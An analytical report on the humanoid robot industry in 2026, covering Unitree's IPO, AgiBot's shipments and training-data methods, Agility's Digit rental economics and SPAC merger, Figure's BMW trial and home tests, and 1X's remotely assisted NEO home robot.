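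Laboratories could remain a good market for some time. According to Yicai, IDC finds that demand from education is spreading from universities to vocational colleges and to AI classes in primary and secondary schools. But a school needs only a few robots, and the investment case depends on employers that would each need hundreds or thousands.

### Unitree's listing and its shares

Unitree filed to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, in March 2026, and the exchange's listing committee approved the application on June 1. Chinese investment banks thought the company could be worth more than 40 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). On August 6, Unitree set a price of 150.8 yuan a share, which valued it at about 60.9 billion yuan ($9 billion), chinatechbite reported in *Unitree Going Public*. That was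 about 220 times its 2025 net profit, or about 100 times profit excluding one-off items.

Unitree sold a tenth of its enlarged share capital for 6.1 billion yuan, well above the 4.2 billion it had planned to raise. Institutions asked for more than 2,700 times as many shares as it had initially set aside for them, although investors in popular offerings often ask for far more than they expect to get. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of large language models, bought 141 million yuan of shares.

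Unitree's shares were volatile from the start. By August 27, the company had lost nearly 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) in market value, according to a headline in Yicai, so its peak value must have been more than three times its value at the offering price. The loss was more than double what venture investors put into humanoid startups between January and November. Unitree keeps the money it raised whatever happens to its shares, but investors told Yicai that the fall would affect the valuations of private robot companies. Venture funds that bought into Unitree's rivals at high valuations usually hope to sell their stakes when those companies go public.

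Unitree intends to put 2.022 billion yuan of the proceeds into AI models for robots, more than its 2025 revenue and over three times what it plans to spend on a new factory. The project includes computing power, large collections of real-world data and automatic labeling. Unitree is known for motors, balance and low prices, but its budget suggests that it now sees the robot's ability to learn tasks as the main limit on sales.

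### AgiBot's robots and customers

AgiBot sells three lines of humanoids: the full-size A series, the roughly half-size X series, and the wheeled G series, which does most of the factory work. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder, said in October that revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. Global Times' report of his figures does not include profit, so AgiBot's growth is harder to judge than Unitree's.

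AgiBot's production claims fit with outside estimates. The company had built 5,000 robots by the end of 2025 and doubled that total within three months, according to Liao in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*. AgiBot reported a cumulative 20,000 by September, or about 15,000 built in 2026. That is close to the 14,300 shipments that Counterpoint's figures imply for the first nine months.

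AgiBot looks much less likely to meet its forecast for the year. In July, the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). To reach even the lower number, it would have to ship more than 25,000 units in the last quarter, well above what all makers together shipped in the third. The forecast may include machines other than humanoids.

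Many of AgiBot's robots entertain or greet people. Counterpoint says companies in China's rental market widely use the small X2 for performances. According to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026), a Chinese news article that reads much like company publicity, more than 300 AgiBot robots have worked at a Chimelong theme park in Zhuhai since September 24. They guide visitors, serve in shops and play table tennis for eight hours a day. Another 100 work as guides in the shops of Aishida, a cookware brand. Customers like these pay partly for novelty, and their interest could fade once humanoids become common.

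The factory deployments are a better test of usefulness. AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. In one factory, the robots separate good products from defective ones with a success rate of 100 percent, according to an AgiBot executive named Yao in the Shanghai government's article. The article does not give the number of attempts. AgiBot needed about four months to get the first workstation running and one to two weeks for each copy of it.

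The shorter setup time makes factory sales more practical, because a customer with 50 identical workstations can spread the initial effort over all of them. But the shorter time doesn't show that the robot can quickly learn a different job. If each new task still takes months, AgiBot's robots will be closer to conventional industrial automation than to the humanoids investors hope for, which could do millions of tasks.

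AgiBot has also prepared to go public. In July 2025 it agreed to buy control of Swancor Advanced Materials, which was already listed in Shanghai, and that October Reuters reported that AgiBot was planning a Hong Kong listing for 2026. The company says it aims for annual revenue of more than 10 billion yuan by 2027, about two and a half times its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

### How AgiBot records its training data

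AgiBot built one of the best-known collections of robot data by teleoperation, using a fleet of about 100 robots in a Shanghai facility with mock homes, shops, restaurants, offices and factory stations. It published the result as AgiBot World, which other developers can download. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes how the team worked:

1. Staff try out a task, such as packing a shopping bag, to confirm that the robot can do it. They then write down how operators should perform it.
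2. An operator sets out the objects, controls the robot's arms and hands through the task, and repeats it many times with different objects and positions. The robot records its camera images and joint movements throughout.
3. Software checks each recording for gaps, such as missing video frames, before uploading it.
4. Annotators compare the recording with the written instructions and label its steps in words. If an operator drops something and recovers, they may keep the recording and mark the mistake, so that a policy can learn how to recover too.
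5. Engineers train a policy on an early batch and run it on a robot. If the robot picks up a bad habit, such as pausing for a long time before it moves, they change the instructions for the next batch.

The last step matters because a policy copies everything in its examples. An operator who hesitates before each grasp will teach the robot to hesitate, and thousands more such recordings would reinforce the hesitation.

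AgiBot World contains more than a million recordings of 217 tasks, totaling 2,976 hours, or about a third of a data-year. In the paper's tests, policies pretrained on AgiBot World performed about 30 percent better on average than those pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, an earlier dataset pooled from many laboratories. Consistent instructions and careful checking seem to have been worth the effort, although AgiBot's data also had an advantage because the tests used the company's own robots, whose bodies matched those in the training data.

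The dataset averages only 30 hours for each of the 100 robots. Reuters reported in May 2025 that about 200 people operated the robots at AgiBot's site for 17 hours a day. At that rate, the robots run for a combined total of about 1,700 hours a day. Even if only a tenth of that time produced usable recordings, the site could match the whole public dataset in less than three weeks, so AgiBot has probably recorded far more than it has released.

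This makes the shortage partly a matter of cost and access. A company with money for robots and operators can produce thousands of hours of data, but it has commercial reasons to keep most of it to itself. AgiBot now sells data services through Maniformer, a platform for collecting and organizing robot data. AgiBot's next model, GO-3, was due in autumn 2026. Robots at customers' sites could eventually supply recordings more cheaply than paid operators in a mock shop, and Counterpoint already describes real shops as important places for gathering training data.

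### Training centers and other public buyers

Chinese local governments pay for similar facilities. In January 2025, a center with national and city backing opened in Shanghai, with room for more than 100 robots from different makers to train at once. Counterpoint says several data and training centers use robots from Leju, a Shenzhen company that ranked fifth in shipments in the first half of 2026. UBTECH won a 159 million yuan order in 2025 from a data collection center in Zigong, Sichuan province.

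A training center helps a robot maker by buying its robots and by producing recordings that may improve later models. The recordings are most useful for the type of robot that made them, so if a center buys from ten makers, developers still have to deal with the embodiment gap between ten sets of hands, cameras and joints. The demand may also be temporary, because once a center has its 100 robots, it has little reason to buy another 100 until better ones come out.

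Chinese public bodies bought 214 million yuan of humanoids and related technology in 2024, up from 4.7 million in 2023, according to tender documents examined by Reuters. That was twice Unitree's entire revenue from humanoids in 2024. Yicai reports that IDC found local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies increased their support in 2026, partly by buying robots, and that government data centers remain a major market.

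Research and education, performances and government data centers still take most shipments, but IDC's figures show their share falling from 83.8 percent in 2025 to 69 percent in the first half of 2026. IDC (2026) put total shipments for 2025 at more than 18,000, so roughly 2,900 robots went to all other uses that year. In the first six months of 2026, the number was about 7,700. Shipments to the three main groups also grew, from about 15,100 in all of 2025 to about 17,200 in the first half of 2026.

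Counterpoint similarly reports that entertainment and performance, together with data production and research, still made up more than 60 percent of first-half shipments. Service and guidance accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics 5 percent. By this count, around 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.

Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of first-half shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. This seems to contradict Counterpoint's 18 percent for factories and warehouses, but the word "commercial" may explain the difference. The two figures are compatible if Smart Analytics Global counts rented dancing robots and shop greeters as commercial uses.

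That 18 percent is far below Counterpoint's January forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. By August, Counterpoint expected service and industrial work to become the main source of growth "over the next five years."

These counts don't measure exactly how much of the demand comes from the state. Many universities and schools in the research category depend on public money, while others are private or foreign. Sales to related companies are even harder to identify. For example, AgiBot promotes a rental service called Sharebot, and a robot sent to a rental fleet could count as a shipment long before an outside customer pays to use it. A cautious reading is that public bodies and the robot industry's own laboratories and data centers still provide a large part of demand, while demand from independent customers is growing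 faster.

### The planning agency's warning

China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said on November 27, 2025, that new industries had to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them startups or companies from other industries. Li warned against letting very similar products flood the market and crowd out research. The agency promised clearer rules for entering and leaving the market, more support for core technology, and shared facilities for training and testing.

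Despite the warning, the national plan for 2026 to 2030 still supports humanoids, as Fortune notes, and local governments have kept buying them. Shared training facilities might reduce duplicated work, since 150 companies don't each need to record a robot opening the same door. But local governments also want robot companies and jobs in their own cities, which gives them a reason to keep weak makers in business. Private investors also kept investing, and Chinese financing for AI-powered robots grew fivefold in the first half of 2026.

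Unitree can point to its profits to answer the charge that humanoid robotics is a bubble, while AgiBot stresses how hard it is to manufacture at scale. AgiBot told Global Times in October that building a working prototype is a separate challenge from making a product fit for mass production, which requires suppliers, quality control and long-term maintenance. Yao also said that AgiBot's factory robots had moved past demonstrating a concept. Both arguments are weaker for the industry as a whole, because most other makers have neither Unitree's profits nor AgiBot's output.

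Sales have become more concentrated since the warning. According to Counterpoint, the five largest makers accounted for 73 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025 and about 85 percent in the third quarter of 2026. All the other makers together shipped around 2,400 robots that quarter. If China still has 150 makers, those outside the top five shipped fewer than 17 each, on average.

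## What an hour of work by Agility's Digit costs

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, sells humanoids to warehouses and factories, where a robot has to be cheaper than a worker. Most humanoids still go to research, performances and data centers, which don't have that requirement. Agility has shipped far fewer robots than Unitree or AgiBot, but it had to disclose its prices, costs and losses before going public in the United States in November 2026. Those disclosures make it possible to estimate what an hour of a humanoid's work costs.

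### Where Digit works

Agility's Digit is about 5 feet 9 inches tall and lifts up to 35 pounds, according to GeekWire. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes its legs as more like a bird's than a person's and its hands as closer to claws.

Digit's best-known job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Mobile robots bring plastic bins, called totes, to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's Arc software coordinates the handoffs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO began with a trial in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. By November 2025, Digit had moved 100,000 totes there. Digit has also worked eight-hour shifts at a Schaeffler bearing plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, according to *AI Is Getting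 a Body* (Beer, 2026), an essay from the venture firm Alumni Ventures.

Very few robots do this work. Agility's October slides list three at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, although Schaeffler has twice said it has three, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Toyota's Canadian plant has contracted for seven and was installing three in April. These three customers therefore have between nine and 18 Digits. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that about 75 are in place worldwide, with a plausible range of 40 to 150, but finds steady daily use only at GXO's and Schaeffler's sites.

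Amazon, an early investor, is no longer an active customer. Agility told GeekWire that the two companies had completed several pilots and that it hoped to work with Amazon again on the next model.

The Digits now at work need other equipment around them. In Georgia, other machines deliver the totes and carry them away. Agility presents its next model, Digit 5, as the first that can share a space with people without barriers, which implies that current Digits can't. GXO plans to put Digits in two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027. Both will start with the current Digit 4, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC* (2026), so they will probably need barriers too. The customer has to give up floor space for this, in addition to paying for the robot.

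### Renting a robot by the month

GXO rents its Digits under an arrangement called robots-as-a-service, or RaaS, in which the maker owns and maintains the robot and charges a regular fee. Hurst, Agility's co-founder, said the aim was to charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor," according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

Agility listed its planned prices for Digit 5 in its S-4 merger filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Renting a robot would cost about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for setup. Buying one would cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

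Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, renting costs $535,000 and buying costs $400,000. Over three years, the two cost almost the same, at $331,000 and $328,000. Buying saves much money only if the robot stays useful well beyond its third year, which is uncertain for such a new product. Agility wrote down $2.8 million of equipment in 2025. In *Agility Robotics*, a close reading of the company's S-4, the investor Sankar (2026) takes this as a sign that older Digits are being retired before five years.

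### What it costs Agility to run one

Beer reports that, by Agility's account, a Digit costs the company $10 to $12 an hour to run, and that this could fall to $2 or $3 as production grows. Sankar reports the filing's figures for parts, installation and service, but no hourly cost from it. At launch, the parts for a Digit 5 will cost about $150,000. Installation adds $15,000, and service adds $15,000 a year, for a total of about $240,000 over five years. Agility expects the parts to cost $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 once it builds 10,000.

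The cost per hour depends on how many hours the robot works. The table shows the five-year cost divided by the hours worked over that period on two schedules, one with two eight-hour shifts on 22 days a month and the other with 20 hours of work every day of the year.

| Scale of production | Parts per robot | Five-year cost | Per hour, two shifts | Per hour, 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
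| At launch | $150,000 | $240,000 | $11.36 | $6.58 |
| 1,000 a year | $75,000 | $165,000 | $7.81 | $4.52 |
| 10,000 a year | $30,000 | $120,000 | $5.68 | $3.29 |

The $10 to $12 figure is consistent with the filing if a Digit works two shifts. The $2 to $3 figure is harder to support. Even with the cheapest parts, a Digit would have to work almost 22 hours a day for five years to cost $3 an hour. To cost $2 an hour, it would have to work 60,000 hours, but five years have only 43,800. Agility would have to cut its service costs as well, or make robots that last longer.

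These figures exclude research, sales and administration. Those costs total $175 million for 2026 in Agility's financial model, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's finances.

### When Digit becomes cheaper than a worker

At an investor event on October 6, Agility's chief financial officer compared the $8,500 monthly fee for Digit with human labor at about $30.50 an hour, including taxes and benefits. At $30 an hour, rounded down, the fee would pay for 283 hours of human work. A Digit that works at a person's pace therefore has to run for more than 283 hours a month to cost the customer less.

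One eight-hour shift a day for 22 days is 176 hours, so each hour costs about $48. A second daily shift halves the hourly cost to about $24. But if Digit works at 80 percent of a person's pace, each hour replaces only $24 of labor, and the break-even point rises to 354 hours, slightly more than two full shifts a day over the 22 days.

Agility's wage figure may also be too high for many warehouses. Sankar starts with the US median for people who move materials by hand, $18.38 an hour, and adds either payroll taxes and benefits or a staffing agency's markup to get $24 to $28. At $24, even a Digit that matches a person's pace needs 354 hours.

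Supervision adds to the cost. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Fortune (2024) that warehouse employees who used to do the physical work were becoming managers of the robots. According to Nexithon Technologies, nobody publishes how often Digit needs a person's help or how much of the time it is out of service. The last two rows of the table therefore use assumed levels of supervision and count the supervisors' time at $30 an hour as well.

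| Assumptions | Break-even hours a month |
|---|---|
| Human pace, labor at $30 an hour | 283 |
| The same, with the setup fee spread over three years | 306 |
| Human pace, labor at $24 an hour | 354 |
| 80 percent of human pace, labor at $30 | 354 |
| Half of human pace, labor at $30 | 567 |
| 80 percent of human pace, one supervisor for ten robots | 405 |
| 80 percent of human pace, one supervisor for three robots | 607 |

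In the last case, the robot would have to work almost exactly 20 hours a day, every day of the year, to break even. On these terms, a site with three robots, like GXO's, could hardly justify a full-time supervisor, while a site with 30 might. Breakdowns increase the hours that must be scheduled. A robot that is out of action for a tenth of its scheduled time needs 393 scheduled hours to complete 354 hours of work.

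Agility charges a fixed fee, so a customer that already runs two shifts pays nothing more to use Digit for a third. Beer argues that many employers can't fill their shifts at all, so they should compare the robot with no output rather than with a worker's wage. Agility could also lower its price. If a robot's five-year cost fell to $120,000, or $2,000 a month, Agility could charge twice that, $4,000 a month. Digit would then match the cost of a $30-an-hour worker with about 133 hours of work a month at human pace, which it could do in one shift a day.

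### How much Digit has worked so far

Neither GXO nor Agility has said how many totes a robot moves in an hour, so 钛媒体 divided the 100,000 totes by the 17 months it took to move them. That gives 196 a day for the whole site, which one person could move in a single shift. 钛媒体 then assumed that Digit works at between a fifth and a fifteenth of a person's pace, and concluded that Digit costs two to seven times as much as a person for the same work.

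That assumption is shaky, because a low total doesn't necessarily mean the robots were slow. They may have run for only a few hours a day, or the warehouse may not have had enough totes for them. But the customer pays the same rent either way. At the new price, one Digit would cost $144,500 over 17 months, or about $1.45 for each of the 100,000 totes. If three Digits moved those totes, the cost would be about $4.30 a tote. A worker who was paid $30 an hour and moved 40 totes an hour would cost 75 cents a tote. GXO's actual price is not public and may be much lower.

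Agility also reports that Digit is about 98 percent accurate at GXO "while on-task," which excludes the time it is off task. At one failure in 50, a robot moving 40 totes an hour would make a mistake roughly every 75 minutes. If a person has to correct each one, supervision could be a substantial cost.

Digits had logged more than 65,000 hours across all customers by May 2026. That is about 870 hours for each of the estimated 75 robots, or five months of single shifts. 钛媒体 assumed that each of nine sites had three to five robots for one to two years. That gives 60 to 200 hours per robot a month, well below 283.

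Finding enough work for Digit is a harder problem than battery life, which doesn't explain the shortfall. Digit 4 can work up to about 16 hours a day with breaks for charging. Digit 5 runs for only 90 minutes at a time but recharges in nine minutes, which would allow almost 22 hours. But nearly all of Digit's paid work is moving totes, according to Beer, so the robot has little to do when the totes stop coming. Agility wants Digit 5 to stack and unstack pallets, tend machines and inspect products as well. The cost of an hour of Digit's work therefore depends in large part on training, because each task it learns could fill idle hours and reduce the cost of all the others.

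GXO's experience fits these estimates. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one, according to a Forbes report cited by Nexithon Technologies. GXO is expanding its use of Digit anyway. It also rents robots from Reflex Robotics and in November signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years. GXO seems to be paying to gain experience early without committing to one supplier.

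### The merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI

Agility went public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public, puts the money in a trust and looks for a private company to merge with. Its shareholders can vote for the merger and still exchange their shares for cash from the trust.

Agility and its SPAC, Churchill Capital Corp XI, announced their merger in June 2026. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion before the new money. On November 2, more than 84 percent of the votes cast favored the merger, which closed on November 4, according to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed at $11.51, above the $10 share price used in the deal, even though the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent that day.

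Shareholder support was weaker than the vote suggests. Shareholders took back $261.8 million, more than 60 percent of the trust, leaving about $164 million for Agility, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics approves merger and prepares Nasdaq debut* (2026). Many investors buy SPAC shares intending to redeem them, so the redemptions don't simply reflect opinions of humanoids. But they reduced the money raised from the expected $620 million or more to about $465 million, before expenses.

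The rest came from investors who chose Agility specifically. A group led by Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, bought $201 million of shares at $10 each, and Agility raised another $100 million after announcing the merger (Turoczy, 2026, *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*).

### Revenue and losses

Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Unitree made a profit that year on about 140 times as much revenue. Investors valued Agility at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times its 2025 sales, so almost all of its value depends on future growth.

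Rentals are central to Agility's plans but brought in very little in 2025. Sankar found that outright sales of robots made up 87 percent of revenue. Rental income was part of a $213,349 line that also included training and other services. At the new price of $8,500 a month, GXO's three robots alone would have brought in $306,000 over the year, so GXO must have had fewer robots for part of 2025 or paid less.

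Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 revenue came from companies with other ties to Agility. One unnamed investor ordered five robots for $1.05 million, or $210,000 each, and accounted for more than half of the year's sales. The investor was willing to pay roughly the planned purchase price, but may have had reasons to buy the robots besides the work they do.

In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. If all of that had been rent at the new price, it would have come from between three and four robots.

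Before the merger, Agility had $103 million in cash at the end of 2025, after using about $100 million during the year, and its management warned that the money would not last another 12 months. Agility projects spending $175 million on research, sales and administration in 2026. The $465 million would cover those expenses for a little over two and a half years at that rate.

But Agility has to pay for the parts before it collects any rent. Sankar calculates that earning back the $150,000 takes about 21 months of fees, after service costs. A fleet of 1,000 robots would tie up $150 million. Lenders might finance 80 percent of that, Sankar suggests, but they would first look at Agility's ability to repay, and its rental income so far gives them little evidence of it.

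### The $300 million order and the forecasts

Agility announced Digit 5 in September with more than $300 million in orders, all from one unnamed customer that Agility describes as a related party. The contract is for 1,000 robots over three years, or about $100,000 per robot a year, close to the standard rent. The customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as its robots go into service. Agility must deduct the warrants' value from its reported revenue.

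The order also depends on Digit 5 being able to do particular jobs, each at a speed that Agility and the customer have to agree on. Each job it masters releases another batch of robots, according to 钛媒体. This protects the customer if Digit 5 turns out to be slow or hard to train, and Agility avoids having to supply 1,000 robots that can't do the work. The $300 million is best understood as the most the contract could bring in.

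Agility's filing includes an illustrative forecast of about 800 Digit 5 robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. By November 2026, Agility had built about ten. Its factory in Salem, Oregon, is designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year, so factory space is not the immediate constraint.

The 2027 figure looks especially difficult to reach. Agility had nine committed customer sites in October and is aiming for up to 25 by the end of 2027. Even with all 25, it would need an average of 32 robots at each to reach 800, and its current customers have eight or fewer each. Digit 5 is also delayed. In the filing, Agility planned to launch it at the end of 2026, but the company now expects to supply its first customers in the first half of 2027 and everyone else around the end of that year. Most of the 800 would therefore have to go to early customers. The buyer of the 1,000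 robots could take many of them, but only as fast as Digit 5 becomes able to do the jobs in that buyer's contract.

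## Figure's factory robot, 1X's home robot and the question of safety

Investors hope humanoids will find very large markets in factories and homes. Figure, based in San Jose, California, began with factory work, while 1X, a Norwegian-American company, is selling a home robot called NEO. Fortune (2025) reported that Figure had raised more than $700 million by April 2025 and that 1X's latest round was $100 million. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that Figure raised more than $1 billion in its Series C in September 2025, at a post-money valuation of $39 billion. That was 15 times its valuation in early 2024, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*.

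Figure and 1X, unlike Unitree and Agility, are private and don't publish detailed accounts. The evidence about them comes mainly from their own statements, one long factory trial and a few outside reports.

### The trial at BMW's plant

During 2025, Figure's second model, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the task. The robot took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, three per cycle, and conventional robot arms then welded them together. Figure 02 had two seconds to place the parts within 5 millimeters of the right position.

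Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW Group says ten. Both give the same totals of about 1,250 hours of operation, more than 90,000 parts and more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. Both also say the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but it can't have done so for the whole period, because ten months of such shifts would come to about 2,200 hours.

Testing probably explains the rest. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that until sometime in March 2025, the robot practiced only outside production hours. It then moved to live production, where a single robot did the same limited task. That February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had written that "a fleet of robots" was already "performing end-to-end operations" for BMW.

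Figure named three measures of progress and gave a target for each, but neither company has published the results.

| Measure | Target | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | No result |
| Accuracy | All three parts placed correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift | No result |
| Interventions, when a person has to pause or reset the robot | None per shift | No count, though Figure refers to "every intervention logged" |
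| Hardware failures | No target given | "Minimal," with the forearm failing most often |

At three parts a cycle, the robot loaded 90,000 parts in 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84. But the hours may include practice and time spent waiting for the line, so the robot may still have met the requirement. If it did, it spent about 700 hours on loading cycles, or 56 percent of its running time.

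At the target accuracy of 99 percent and an average pace of 240 cycles per ten-hour shift, the robot would load the fixture wrongly two or three times a shift. If a person had to correct each error, the robot would miss its target of no interventions.

The forearm failed most often because it has to provide three independent movements in a small space without overheating. In Figure 02, a small circuit board in the forearm relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed the board and its moving cables from the next model, Figure 03, and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the computer. Months of repeated factory work can expose this kind of weakness better than a short demonstration.

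### What one repeated task can and can't show

The trial shows that a humanoid can do useful work on a production line for months. BMW says the move from the laboratory to the factory was faster than expected and that the robot worked safely and precisely. But BMW tested it in favorable conditions, choosing the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff had long experience introducing new machines.

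The robot did much the same task about 30,000 times, which doesn't show how quickly it could learn a different job or how it would cope with parts that arrived jumbled. Without knowing how often people intervened, we also can't tell how much human labor it saved.

The task didn't clearly require legs either. Figure estimates that the robot walked more than 200 miles on a factory floor, or about 11 meters per cycle. BMW's first European trial of a humanoid, at its Leipzig plant, uses Hexagon's AEON, which moves on wheels. BMW planned to start the main phase in summer 2026, with AEON working in both battery assembly and component production, which would test whether one robot can do several jobs.

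Figure's next job at Spartanburg, which BMW Group (2026) announced in June 2026, should also reveal more. Figure 03 is to sort parts for the assembly line, picking them out of large, unsorted containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order that workers will need them. Recognizing and grasping parts in changing positions is closer to what a general-purpose robot would need to do. BMW says the task is common in car factories, so a robot that mastered it could be useful at many sites.

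### Figure's production in 2026

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November 2026. Figure says the robot costs 90 percent less than Figure 02. Figure has also finished designing Figure 04 and has more than $2 billion in cash. Its announced funding totals at least $1.7 billion, so either the Series C raised well over $1 billion or Figure has raised more since.

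Most of the new robots seem to be at Figure itself. In a podcast interview published on November 16, Adcock described "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, Modern Robotics reports. That leaves few for customers. Modern Robotics names two, BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands. AgiBot, by comparison, shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months of the year. Adcock says Figure's factory could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate, but that capacity is weak evidence of demand.

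Figure has already retired the BMW model. On September 30, Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced that most of the Figure 02 fleet was gone and that maintaining it no longer made sense. Figure trained some of the robots to jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry, partly because dismantling them would have taken its engineers too long. It had introduced the model only about two years earlier. At that pace, customers may want to replace a robot well before the end of the five years Agility expects one to last.

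In September, Figure agreed to buy $3.5 billion of computing power for training from the British cloud company Nscale. That is considerably more than the cash Figure reported in November. In the announcement, Adcock said that Figure was "largely constrained by data and compute" in its effort to bring humanoids to every home.

To get more data, Figure runs a platform called Index, to which about 210,000 people in 112 countries upload videos each week. Koetsier reports that it supplies 81 minutes of training data every second, which is about 117,000 hours, or 13 years, of data a day. At this rate, Figure collects as many hours of data in two hours as the entire robot dataset used for the robot model π0 contains. The comparison overstates the value of Index's data, because video of people doesn't contain robot commands and many of the recordings may be of little use. But Figure's experience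 suggests that a company with enough money can now collect recordings of everyday activity very quickly.

### Figure's tests in 30 homes

Figure tested the value of human data in homes where its robots had never trained. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the policy, Helix 2.5, completed 56 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior.

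This is good evidence that a lack of data had been holding Figure's robots back. Data from people helped despite the embodiment gap. The result is also more informative than most demonstrations, because Figure gave the number of homes, the number of attempts and a strict definition of success. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, an average of about eight out of 14 per home.

But a household would notice the failures. If each chore had an independent 56 percent chance of success, the robot would complete three in a row only 18 percent of the time. Someone would have to check its work and often finish it. Figure is also the only source for these numbers, and Modern Robotics notes that nobody has independently tested how the company's robots perform in homes.

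In the November podcast, Adcock said a Figure robot might be able to do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but stressed that he couldn't promise it. He also said Figure would sell to consumers only after proving that the robot was safe and reliable. He told employees in November that a newer model might be the first sign of general intelligence in robots, which he called "baby AGI." Repeating the 30-home test with that model would show how much it improves on the earlier one.

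### NEO's price and abilities

1X is offering its home robot, NEO, before it can do most chores by itself. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a $200 deposit, according to the Polish article *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 40 months, if the robot still works and does what the owner wants.

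In July 2026, Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) described it on October 9 as available for pre-order, but *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026), a buyer's guide updated on October 24, says it ships to US homes. Deliveries had probably only just begun by late October, if at all.

According to 1X's specifications, which Mchunu lists, NEO is about 1.68 meters tall and weighs 30 kilograms. It has a soft body under a washable cover, and its battery lasts about four hours. 1X says the robot can lift up to 70 kilograms and carry 25. Each hand has 22 powered degrees of freedom, which is within McKinsey's range for a human hand.

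The hands are an important part of 1X's case for NEO. Tendons move the fingers, much as in a human hand, and sensors let the robot detect contact and control its grip. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) says these abilities matter for objects such as glassware, but that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

### How remote operators help

When NEO can't do a chore, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset can do it by controlling the robot remotely. According to the Russian magazine Computerra, NEO was already on sale in October but worked under an operator's control. Hale also warns buyers about this reliance on remote operation.

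The arrangement lets 1X sell the robot while it is still learning. The robot can record each session as a training example, much as AgiBot's robots do in their mock homes and shops. 1X can then retrain the policy on the larger dataset and send the new version to every NEO.

But NEO's recordings come from real homes, and many of them will cover the tasks that the current policy performs worst on. If 1,000 homes each used an operator for an hour a week, 1X would collect 52,000 hours in a year, or about six data-years, more than twice the amount used to train LingBot-VLA.

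The cost of operators limits how much 1X can rely on them. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours, less than one hour a day, and leaves nothing for the robot. 1X therefore needs its policies to take over quickly, or it will keep paying for remote housekeepers as well as expensive robots.

### A stranger's view of the home

Remote operation lets a stranger look around someone's home, and Mielnik reports doubts about privacy. NEO could reveal more than a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera because it stands at human height, can open cupboards and may handle letters or medicine. The operator can also move things in the home, so a stolen account could be dangerous as well as intrusive.

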